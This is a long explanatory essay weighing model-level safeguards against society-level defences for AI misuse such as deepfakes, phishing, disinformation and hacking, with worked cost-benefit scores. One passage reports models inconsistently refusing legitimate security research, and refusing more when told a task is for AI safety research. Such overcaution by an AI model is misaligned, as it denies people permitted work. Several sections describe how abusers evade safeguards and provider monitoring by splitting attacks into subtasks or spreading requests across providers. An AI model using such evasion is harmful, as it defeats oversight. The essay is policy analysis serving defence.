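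The centre left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. In the United States it is illegal to generate such material even to test a safeguard, which makes OpenAI's protections harder to check, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Kale and colleagues report that other developers test with substitute concepts or avoid such tests. Outsiders can therefore verify very little about model-level fixes for this harm, even though it has the clearest case for them.

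### What a leaky barrier can do

The success rate in a safeguard test measures how often a determined tester gets through. The effect on abuse also depends on how many people are that determined. Suppose 1,000 people ask a popular chatbot for a sexual deepfake. If 600 give up when it refuses, 250 go to another tool and 150 find a way past the refusal, the safeguard has prevented 600 images, even though 400 people got what they wanted. If only 100 give up, it has prevented 100 images and mostly moved the abuse elsewhere.

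Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. A hypothetical developer has experts attack its safeguards, estimates the effort they needed, and uses that estimate to model how much misuse would remain. This is better than treating every jailbreak as proof of failure. But somebody also has to estimate how many people would give up, which is much harder to find out than how much effort a jailbreak takes. X's restrictions on Grok's image editing come closer to testing how many would give up than anything done in a laboratory.

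Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because screening, access checks and account reviews all need a company between the user and the model, and someone can run an open-weight model at home without one. Kale and colleagues report that offenders already use their own computers to retrain open models on child sexual abuse images.

Filtering a model's training data survives release better than the other fixes. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and their collaborators filtered knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a language model's training data, then tried to train it back in. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Retraining on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, though it weakened the other safeguards they tested. These results are encouraging for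 dangerous knowledge that a model has to learn from its training data, but less so for sexual images, which a generator may be able to assemble from harmless parts. Some researchers hope to build models that break down when somebody retrains them for a forbidden task. Developing such a model often means training it on that task first, which the law makes very difficult for child sexual abuse images.

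Supporters can reply that open-weight models hinder casual abusers, but this is true only when abusers have to find, set up and retrain a model themselves, which takes more patience than typing a request into a chatbot. *Nudify tools* are apps or websites sold to turn ordinary photos of people into nude or sexual images. Their makers use open models that they or others have adapted for the purpose, so the customer only needs a photo. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. A reputable cloud company could probably comply, but the owner of a nudify tool has little reason to report their own customers.

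## The case for acting on society

Open-weight models are a practical obstacle to model-level fixes, though better engineering may one day reduce it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2024) raises a problem that would remain even if nobody got past a safeguard. Much misuse breaks none of the model's rules, because each request looks acceptable.

A model usually lacks the facts that would show whether a request is harmful, and an abuser can leave them out. If a developer trains the model to help with such requests, it will also help abusers, but if it is trained to refuse, it will also turn away honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model.

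### An ordinary email with a bad link

Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails to a particular person using public information about that person. Such an email might tell an engineer that her project has an urgent deadline and that she needs to open an attachment. Honest managers often send the same message. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page. The person asking for the text doesn't have to show either to the model, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

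The Russian campaign fits this argument even better than their own example, because a model that opened the link would have reached the email provider's genuine sign-in page and found nothing wrong.

Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer trained a model never to write anything false. A propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story about a nurse who died a week after a vaccination, then post the summary under a headline hinting that the vaccine killed her. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. If that figure compares total effects, it may mostly reflect how many people saw each kind of post, and a single lie could still do more harm to each reader. Either way, a model that refused to write falsehoods would not prevent most of that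 harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor make few exceptions. They mention child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, but most requests that help a fraudster or a propagandist resemble neither.

### What an account history adds

A model handling a single request lacks context, but the company running it often knows more. Anthropic's investigators uncovered a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users, and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. A request for a profile page or a friendly opening message would look innocent by itself. According to TechRadar, the scam operation in Poipet used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. An honest business is unlikely to need material for all three.

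Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable it found, so they are weak evidence of what share of abusers account reviews catch. Abusers can also split their work into separate requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who seek remote jobs under false identities. Like honest applicants, they ask for a cover letter and then for help with interview questions. A provider can detect the scheme only by comparing the requests of many users. An attacker can also combine the answers using a weaker model on their own computer, so that the provider never handles the last step. If the attacker divides the requests among several providers, none of them has the whole history.

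Reviews also reduce privacy, because the provider has to keep the conversations. Some business customers have arrangements under which it keeps none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that helps these customers find misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage. The tool is probably more useful when a criminal has stolen a company's access key than when the customer is the criminal.

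This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour monitoring. But it shows that "outside the model" covers more than society-level measures, since account bans are model-level fixes too. Their argument is much stronger against relying on refusals than against asking providers to do more.

### Agents that know more of the plan

A request for one email contains almost no evidence of the scheme behind it, but an agent that carries out a whole task over many steps may have access to a good deal. Anthropic describes the change in its recent cyber cases as a move from assistant to orchestrator. A request to rebuild a piece of malware until a security product stops detecting it is far more suspicious than a request to mention a deadline in an email, though professional security testers sometimes need the same work done.

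In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a multi-step attack in which an attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes personalised messages and uses the stolen passwords. They consider none of these tasks malicious in itself, though that is hard to accept for using stolen passwords. They argue that the harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, and that only the attacker's own code contains this information. This is correct if the attacker writes that code and keeps the plan private, but an attacker who gives the plan to an AI agent also gives it the missing context.

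Careful attackers will avoid showing any one agent the whole attack. *Magnet* (2026) describes attacks split into subtasks, in which each agent receives at most the product of an earlier step and is never told the purpose. More context does not guarantee that a model will notice harmful intent, either. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that models gave more help when testers described the tasks in innocent terms, and that they struggled to recognise harmful intent over longer exchanges.

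Still, splitting up an attack takes effort. An abuser who wants an agent to run the campaign has to reveal much of it. To reveal nothing, the abuser must coordinate the pieces personally or find another model to do it. Agents are therefore likely to give a provider more chances to catch lazy abusers, but perhaps not many more to catch spies.

A developer could also deliberately give the model more context, for example by letting it see a user's web searches before it decides whether to help. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes this on security grounds. Such access violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires, and it creates a store of personal data that someone could steal. This objection is strong against reading people's search history, but weaker against using requests that the provider has already received.

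### When refusing everyone is worth it

Models sometimes refuse ordinary work. The internet security company Cloudflare tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, without the safeguards meant for general release. According to the account quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Model organic refusal inconsistency*, the model sometimes resisted legitimate security research, but inconsistently. Explaining an honest purpose doesn't always help. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small test of four older models, found that adding those words to a harmless task raised refusals in two of them.

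But wrongly refusing a request and wrongly helping with one don't do equal harm, and a developer may be able to decide which mistake to risk without knowing anything about the individual user. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor, who first listed sexual deepfakes as an exception to their rule, could later call them an excellent example of it and still support a blanket refusal of nude images, at least for closed models.

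A little arithmetic makes the reasoning clearer. Let *p* be the share of requests of some kind that come from abusers, *h* the damage prevented by refusing one of them, and *b* the loss to each honest user who gets a refusal. Refusing everybody is the better policy when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests for a persuasive work email comes from a phisher, that refusing the phisher prevents $200 of damage on average, and that a refusal costs an honest user $1 of time. Refusing all 1,000 would prevent $200 of damage and cost $999. Now suppose that 1 in 20 requests for a realistic nude image is aimed at a real person who has not consented. If we value the harm to that person at $1,000 and an honest user's loss again at $1, refusing all 20 would prevent $1,000 of damage and cost $19.

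These numbers are invented, and putting a dollar value on humiliation is crude. But the second result is fairly robust. With the same costs, a blanket refusal would remain worthwhile until the share of abusive requests fell to about 1 in 1,000.

In the inequality, context changes *p* for a particular user. If an account has already registered web addresses that imitate a bank's, the chance that its next email is a phishing email might be 1 in 2, and refusing is clearly right. Displacement lowers *h*, because refusing someone who immediately gets the same text from another model prevents almost nothing. So the argument from missing context is strongest when there are few abusers among many honest users, the provider has little other information, and other tools are easy to find. Phishing emails often meet all three conditions, but for nude images of identifiable people, abusers are not a small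 minority of users.

### Judging a system where people use it

Engineers outside AI have long held that safety depends on context. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes safety as "fundamentally a system property" and holds that software by itself cannot be unsafe. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that needs different precautions depending on where it is used. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the force it can use must be limited. In a factory, maintenance staff may be most at risk, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

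Some standards let engineers assess a component before they know how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a car's electric motor, because the analysis had to cover every arrangement of motors and wheels that a customer might choose. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applied this thinking to AI. A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the people around it as one system. The paper proposes testing at three layers and illustrates them with misinformation. The first layer is capability testing, which can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the model and whether the app labels its output, so the second layer involves studying people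 as they use the system. The third covers wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people believe.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations up to October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities and few tested the other two layers. They called this the context gap. The count is now three years old, but the same reasoning appears in Jackson and colleagues' 2026 warning about tests of hacking skill.

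Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, make a case for better evidence, though people sometimes cite their work in support of society-level measures. They call capability tests critical but insufficient, and they point out that developers often still control the interactions that lead to harm. If a study found that lonely users trusted a chatbot too much, the best response might well be to change the chatbot.

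### Defences where the attack lands

Supporters of society-level measures have to show that these measures work, and *AI as Normal Technology* makes that case most fully. It recommends defending the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means scanning email, blocking dangerous websites in the browser, building protections into operating systems and training staff. A mail filter works whether a person, a chatbot or an open-weight model wrote the message, so it remains useful when an attacker changes models. Honest users can still ask a model for help with their emails. The filter also reduces losses that would have happened without AI, which no model-level fix can do.

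These defences also have gaps. The 2024 essay described email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses as the best protection against phishing. Address lists would not have caught the sign-in page in the Russian campaign, because the page was genuine. In such cases, defenders can sometimes redesign the procedure that attackers abuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still test models, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead these tests because developers have a reason not to run them. A developer that built a powerful attack system around its own model, and found that it worked, would have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous that it couldn't fix.

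The same capabilities can help defenders. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find faults in software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. A model that refused to look for security flaws would be useless for this, while determined attackers might train their own tools. Defenders are among the honest users in the inequality above, and they can lose far more than a dollar from a refusal.

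More generally, *AI as Normal Technology* wants governments to build resilience. It groups the possible policies into four kinds:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the capacity to act, for instance through technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers
- specific preparations, including early-warning systems and defences against known dangers
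- keeping AI competitive and widely available, including through open releases of models

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first three worthwhile whatever happens with AI. They recommend the fourth more cautiously, because it could make a future superintelligent system harder to control. More immediately, a policy that strengthens society against one harm can make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay reported that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a substantial amount in sexual deepfakes.

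In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take their evidence that resilience works mainly from computer security. On the early internet, worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, testing their products automatically, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government help with security might have reduced the damage.

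Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident about this field. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, from September 2026, they write that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking and that it may soon give attackers the advantage. They see this as a reason to strengthen defences urgently. Such rapid improvement also weakens the historical analogy, since defenders had years to adapt to the worms. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were recommending a broad portfolio of defences. It includes alignment (training models to behave as intended) and centres on resilience, which they consider the most neglected part.

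Resilience is also hard to measure. Testers can count how often a jailbreak works, but there is no equally simple test for a country. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of three things: how exposed a society is, how well it could respond to a shock, and what it is doing to prepare for later ones. For cyberattacks, these might include how quickly organisations install security updates and how many trained specialists a country has. Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found several areas to improve, such as medical stockpiles and government security practices. They could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how much was enough. A government that spends money on resilience may not find out whether it helped until an attack comes.

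### Who pays for the defences

Defences outside the model take money and effort, and much of the burden falls on people who did nothing to create the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, people can no longer trust a picture because it looks realistic, so everyone has to learn new ways of checking what they see. They expect dozens of such adjustments.

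The 2026 essay on government intervention says one advantage of resilience is that it does not impose costs on AI companies. Critics could object that the burden then falls on others. The essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences, and most of these have little money to spare. Some of the burden also falls on individuals, whose capacity to cope may be shrinking. The futurist Cascio (2026) argues in *The current form of AI can actively weaken every characteristic* that today's AI can undermine human resilience, in some cases seemingly by design.

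For many harms, developers could help pay for defences that others install. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a government could fund a school's network security in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan now also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. That liability would not cover a fraudster who only asked a chatbot for a letter, so the companies would still avoid much of the cost of ordinary misuse.

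Money does less for victims of sexual deepfakes, but society-level measures can target the apps and their payment systems without requiring anything of the victims. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

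## The case for deciding harm by harm

A blanket refusal can make sense for nude images but not for work emails, even though the model lacks the same kind of fact in both cases. Some people conclude that the choice between model-level fixes and society-level measures should be made separately for each harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, turned this idea into a test for when limits on a capability are warranted.

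Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect limits on what a model can do to be blunt. A platform or a court can instead look at what a person made and how they used it. This is partly why societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by finding and punishing the people responsible. But there are many exceptions. For example, commercial drones have built-in virtual boundaries and hover in place when they cross one, and an international treaty restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

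### When to limit a capability

Anderljung and Hazell think a limit on capability is easier to justify when other measures don't work well enough. Nobody can reliably defend a city against a nuclear weapon, so states try to stop others from getting one. By this test, the case for limiting capability is stronger for sexual deepfakes than for phishing.

The harm should also be large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs, did so little good that society would have lost nothing if a limit had made it useless. A model for discovering medicines may do far more good than harm, but in 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of such a model and within hours had a list of over 40,000 toxins. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a danger of that size justifies spending a lot to develop a safeguard that doesn't interfere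 with the medical work.

Finally, the limit should be targeted. Their best examples are measures that don't block anything, such as watermarks and logs of what each account produced. Honest users hardly notice them, and they help platforms and the police act later.

Anderljung and Hazell join these conditions with "and" in their abstract, but in the fuller discussion they treat them as factors that strengthen the case. The latter approach seems more sensible, since a severe enough harm could justify a fairly blunt limit. They also use "capability" broadly, to include the chemicals a poisoner needs and the convincing social media accounts a propagandist needs. An identity check for opening such an account therefore limits capability in their sense, although it is a society-level measure.

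### A score for each measure

Nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. They score it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-use tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

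The Value Ratio describes the situation before anyone acts, and the Targetedness Ratio describes the measure. Their product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a measure does more good than harm if the product is above 1. The inequality for refusing everybody, given in the case for acting on society, is the special case in which the measure catches everyone in both groups.

Anderljung and Hazell also define the Targetedness Ratio in words, as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in harm. This inverts their equation. Under the wording, a careless filter would score higher than a careful one, so they must have meant the equation.

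Harm and value here include effects on third parties. If academics lose access to a model, society also loses their scrutiny of it. But blocking misuse can protect third parties too. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it, which would make email less useful for everyone.

### An image filter and an email filter

A hypothetical image generator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are attempts to make a sexual deepfake. Each deepfake does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate picture does good. A filter blocks 80 percent of the deepfake attempts and 2 percent of the legitimate requests. Half of the blocked abusers get their picture from another tool, so blocking an attempt prevents half of its harm on average. A blocked legitimate user loses the full value of the picture.

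Value Ratio = (10,000 ÷ 990,000) × 50 ≈ 0.5

Targetedness Ratio = (80 ÷ 2) × (0.5 ÷ 1) = 20

Score ≈ 10

The filter blocks 8,000 deepfakes, but abusers make 4,000 of them elsewhere. The other 4,000 would each have done 50 units of harm, so the filter prevents 200,000 units of harm. It also blocks 19,800 legitimate pictures worth one unit each, a loss of 19,800 units.

This filter stops more than twice as many honest people as abusers. Anderljung and Hazell expected the same of real filters on image requests. Such a filter might reject any request containing "breast stroke" but allow a violent scene if the user called the blood "red liquid". They present this as a serious difficulty, and it is one for honest users whose requests are refused. But by their own formula the filter can still be well worth having, because a deepfake does so much more harm than a refusal.

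A filter for a model that writes emails might receive 1,000,000 requests, only 1,000 of them from phishers. It cannot distinguish phishers from other users, so it blocks 30 percent of both groups. As before, a misuse is 50 times as bad as a legitimate use is good, and half of the blocked phishers succeed elsewhere.

Value Ratio = (1,000 ÷ 999,000) × 50 ≈ 0.05

Targetedness Ratio = (30 ÷ 30) × (0.5 ÷ 1) = 0.5

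Score ≈ 0.025

The email filter prevents 7,500 units of harm and destroys almost 300,000 units of benefit. The image filter's score is about 400 times as high. A factor of ten comes from the larger share of abusers among its users, and a factor of 40 comes from its better ability to distinguish abusers from other users.

An email filter that caught 30 percent of phishers could block no more than 0.75 percent of honest users and still break even, a ratio of 40 to 1. A 2023 OpenAI classifier with a different task, recognising AI-written text, caught 26 percent of such text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

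Another useful check is how wrong the assumptions could be before the verdict changed. The image filter would still break even if about 95 percent of the abusers it blocked succeeded elsewhere, or if a deepfake were only five times as bad as a legitimate picture is good. Few people would put the harm that low. The email filter would break even only if a phishing email were about 2,000 times as bad as an ordinary email is good. That is unlikely for the average phishing email, since most fail. It could well be true of an email that gives an attacker access to a drone maker's files, but the people who send those are also among the most likely to find another tool.

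Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar conclusion about phishing, though without calculations. They want developers to log suspicious requests and investigate the accounts behind them, but they think better systems for flagging dangerous messages may be the most effective measures.

### What a passing score leaves out

Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that measures can be expensive and can restrict freedom or privacy, but their equation has no term for money. Suppose the image filter costs $1 million a year. It does about 180,000 units of good after subtracting the lost pictures. If the same million would pay for a faster takedown service that did 400,000 units of good, the filter would be the worse purchase, despite its score of 10. A passing score shows only that a measure would be better than doing nothing if it were free.

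A measure can also pass without being set at the right strictness. If the developer tightened the image filter until it blocked 90 percent of deepfakes and 10 percent of legitimate pictures, the score would fall to about 2.3, still well above 1. But the tightening would prevent only 25,000 more units of harm and destroy another 79,200 units of benefit. The developer should therefore score each change to a filter as well as the whole filter.

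Deciding harm by harm can also lead to rejecting worthwhile measures, because some measures work against several harms at once. Suppose an identity check imposes a burden of 10 units on honest users and prevents 4 units each of fraud, hacking and sexual deepfakes. The burden outweighs the benefit for any one of these harms, but the check prevents 12 units in total and is worth having. The same is true of many society-level measures, such as training more police officers to handle digital evidence. Anyone who decides harm by harm has to add up a measure's benefits across all the harms before rejecting it.

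### How much harm a model adds

The formula needs a figure for the harm a measure would prevent, but some of that harm would happen even without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security and tried it on two kinds of misuse.

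| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat: who would do what, and with which resources? | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk: what happens without open models? | Attackers have long used automated tools to find flaws | People used Photoshop, then face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
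| 3. Existing defences: what protects people already? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary computers |
| 4. Marginal risk: what do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Vast numbers of images, made without skill once somebody has tailored a model to the victim |
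| 5. Ease of defence: can people counter the addition? | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible; acting against tailored models and the images is |
| 6. Uncertainty: what does the answer assume? | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, partly on anonymous or encrypted platforms |

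Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual deepfakes. In both cases, nobody can recall the model or watch how people use it. The conclusions differ because defenders also benefit from a tool that finds flaws, but victims of sexual deepfakes get no such benefit.

A high marginal risk does not always justify a model-level fix. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added a lot to the risk of sexual deepfakes, but that even robust safeguards on future models would leave the released ones in circulation. They therefore recommended action against the distribution of specially adapted models and of the images.

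The framework is also useful for checking other people's claims. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they did not call those studies wrong. Showing that a model can describe a dangerous virus, for example, tells us little about the added danger without a comparison to what a search engine would have found.

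Later evidence supports the finding on deepfakes. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants analysed more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Not all of the variants were for sexual images, though many had labels suggesting that they were, and the download count does not show how many images people made.

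The finding on software flaws has held up less well. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests the hacking skills of open and closed models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

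People still disagree about how much damage follows. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April would have sped up existing trouble without changing its nature. After a wave of critical software flaws became known in October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous. One reason for standing by it is that finding a flaw is a single step in an attack. The Firefox attacker, for example, would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

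The 2024 verdict of "low" should therefore not guide a decision in 2026 without a new analysis. It was based on the assumption, set out in the sixth step, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and it could be overturned if that assumption fails. Deciding harm by harm also gives poor answers if the harms are defined too broadly. Kapoor and colleagues warned that writing malware needs a separate analysis from finding flaws, although people often treat both as "cybersecurity".

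### Who supplies the numbers

Anderljung and Hazell end by asking researchers for empirical estimates of the tradeoff. The information needed for those estimates is scattered. A developer knows how many requests its filter blocked, but not how many abusive ones got through. Police and victims see some of the resulting harm but often can't tell which model was involved. Hardly anyone can see where a blocked abuser went next. In 2024, *AI safety is not a model property* said that developers published too little for outsiders to judge how well even their monitoring of misuse worked.

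Estimates of marginal risk are not much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

Such comparisons are possible, though. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it compared them with open and closed models that were already available, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company relied more on this comparison than it had in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public.

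But how much risk a model adds depends on the baseline, which the developer usually chooses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If a dozen chatbots can already write phishing emails, a thirteenth adds almost no risk compared with existing models, even if chatbots as a group have added a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions also accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the total harm by 5 percent, which might look acceptable each time, the total would rise by 63 percent.

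Companies can also use a rival's model as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might then relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict safeguards on one model achieve little in that case, which is reasonable if an abuser can easily switch models. Williams and colleagues object that companies often lack the information to judge a competitor's model or its safeguards, and that some harms grow with the number of people using a risky model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticises the lack of a baseline shared across organisations. A regulator could set one, which would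 make it harder for a company to adjust the baseline to suit its own release.

Even with good data, averages can hide differences among abusers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of an AI system that both attackers and defenders could use. Withholding the system delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. In the main scenario, skilled attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. The chance of having found one within a year is 61 percent for a skilled attacker and 50 percent for an ordinary defender, so the restriction would hold back defenders more. But casual abusers seldom look for substitutes, and the restriction could stop most of them.

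The same problem affects the two filters. If half of the blocked misusers succeed elsewhere, they could be the dangerous half, with only the casual misusers giving up. The filter would then prevent much less than half of the harm. An analyst who suspects this should score the two groups separately.

Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, over thousands of combinations of values for 13 inputs. Each policy was best for some combinations, but how often depended strongly on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. A model like this can show which facts matter, but somebody still has to measure them.

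For now, the method is most useful when the score is so far from 1 that rough numbers are enough, as with both filters. If one plausible set of numbers gives 0.5 and another gives 3, the result is inconclusive, and people will probably fall back on their general preference for acting on models or on society.

Developers could narrow that range by publishing how many legitimate and abusive requests their filters block in tests. Anderljung and Hazell advise keeping the details of how detection works secret, because people could use them to evade it, just as drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. But a developer can report how often a filter makes mistakes without explaining how to get past it. Researchers could also ask people whose requests were refused what they did next, although abusers may not answer honestly. The weight of 50 can't be measured, because it is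 a judgment about how many lost pictures are as bad as one deepfake. A developer shouldn't set that weight alone, since it loses customers when its filter is too strict and bears little of the harm when it is too lax.

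## Political misinformation: how much does AI add?

People forged quotations and staged photographs for political ends long before AI, so how much AI adds depends on what limited misinformation before. If convincing lies used to be hard to make, AI has removed an obstacle, and limiting what models can do might restore part of it. But if lies were always easy to make, and the hard part was getting voters to see and believe them, AI adds little and limiting models can prevent little.

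### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would make little difference to elections. After much of the world voted in 2024, they checked the prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used WIRED magazine's database of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections.

They first sorted the cases by intent. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question, or a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI avatars to present the news so that the government could not retaliate against them, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out. Four of the other 39 cases were scams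 that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. The best-known case was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. The American telecoms regulator fined the man behind it $6 million, under rules on automated calls that apply with or without AI.

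Many people who make political misinformation don't use AI. They make *cheap fakes*, which are misleading media produced by cutting, slowing, staging or relabelling. Somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In the 2024 American election, the News Literacy Project found that cheap fakes were used seven times as often as AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1.

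These findings are good evidence that AI was not necessary for the deceptions people noticed in 2024, but weaker evidence about those that went unnoticed. A database of known cases leaves out any fake that nobody recognised, and those are presumably the most convincing. The ratios may be biased in a similar way, since a fact-checker can often expose a recycled video by finding the original, while a newly generated picture has no original to find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 78 entries is surprisingly few and that some may be missing, though they point out that another list, covering a longer period, has only 133.

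The cost estimates are also for single items. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of Russia's operation against the 2016 American election. At $200 each, they would cost about $200,000 a week, although most were posts, comments and memes, which are much cheaper than an edited video. A state such as Russia can afford that but a small group can't, so AI may matter more to operations that were never affordable than to the ones people already worry about.

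### Supply and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan make a more general argument that would hold even if AI made production free. They divide the causes of misinformation into supply and demand. Supply comes from people who want clicks, partisans who want their side to win, and states that want influence. Demand comes from people who look for information that fits what they already believe. They aren't very critical of a story that suits them, so a crude fake is good enough, and people on the other side will reject even a polished one.

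On this view, extra misinformation competes for the attention of the same small group of partisans, who already have as much as they want, so producing more or less of it changes little. The remedies, such as rebuilding the finances of journalism and reducing the polarisation that makes people distrust it, are slow. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which both parties can reach voters equally well.

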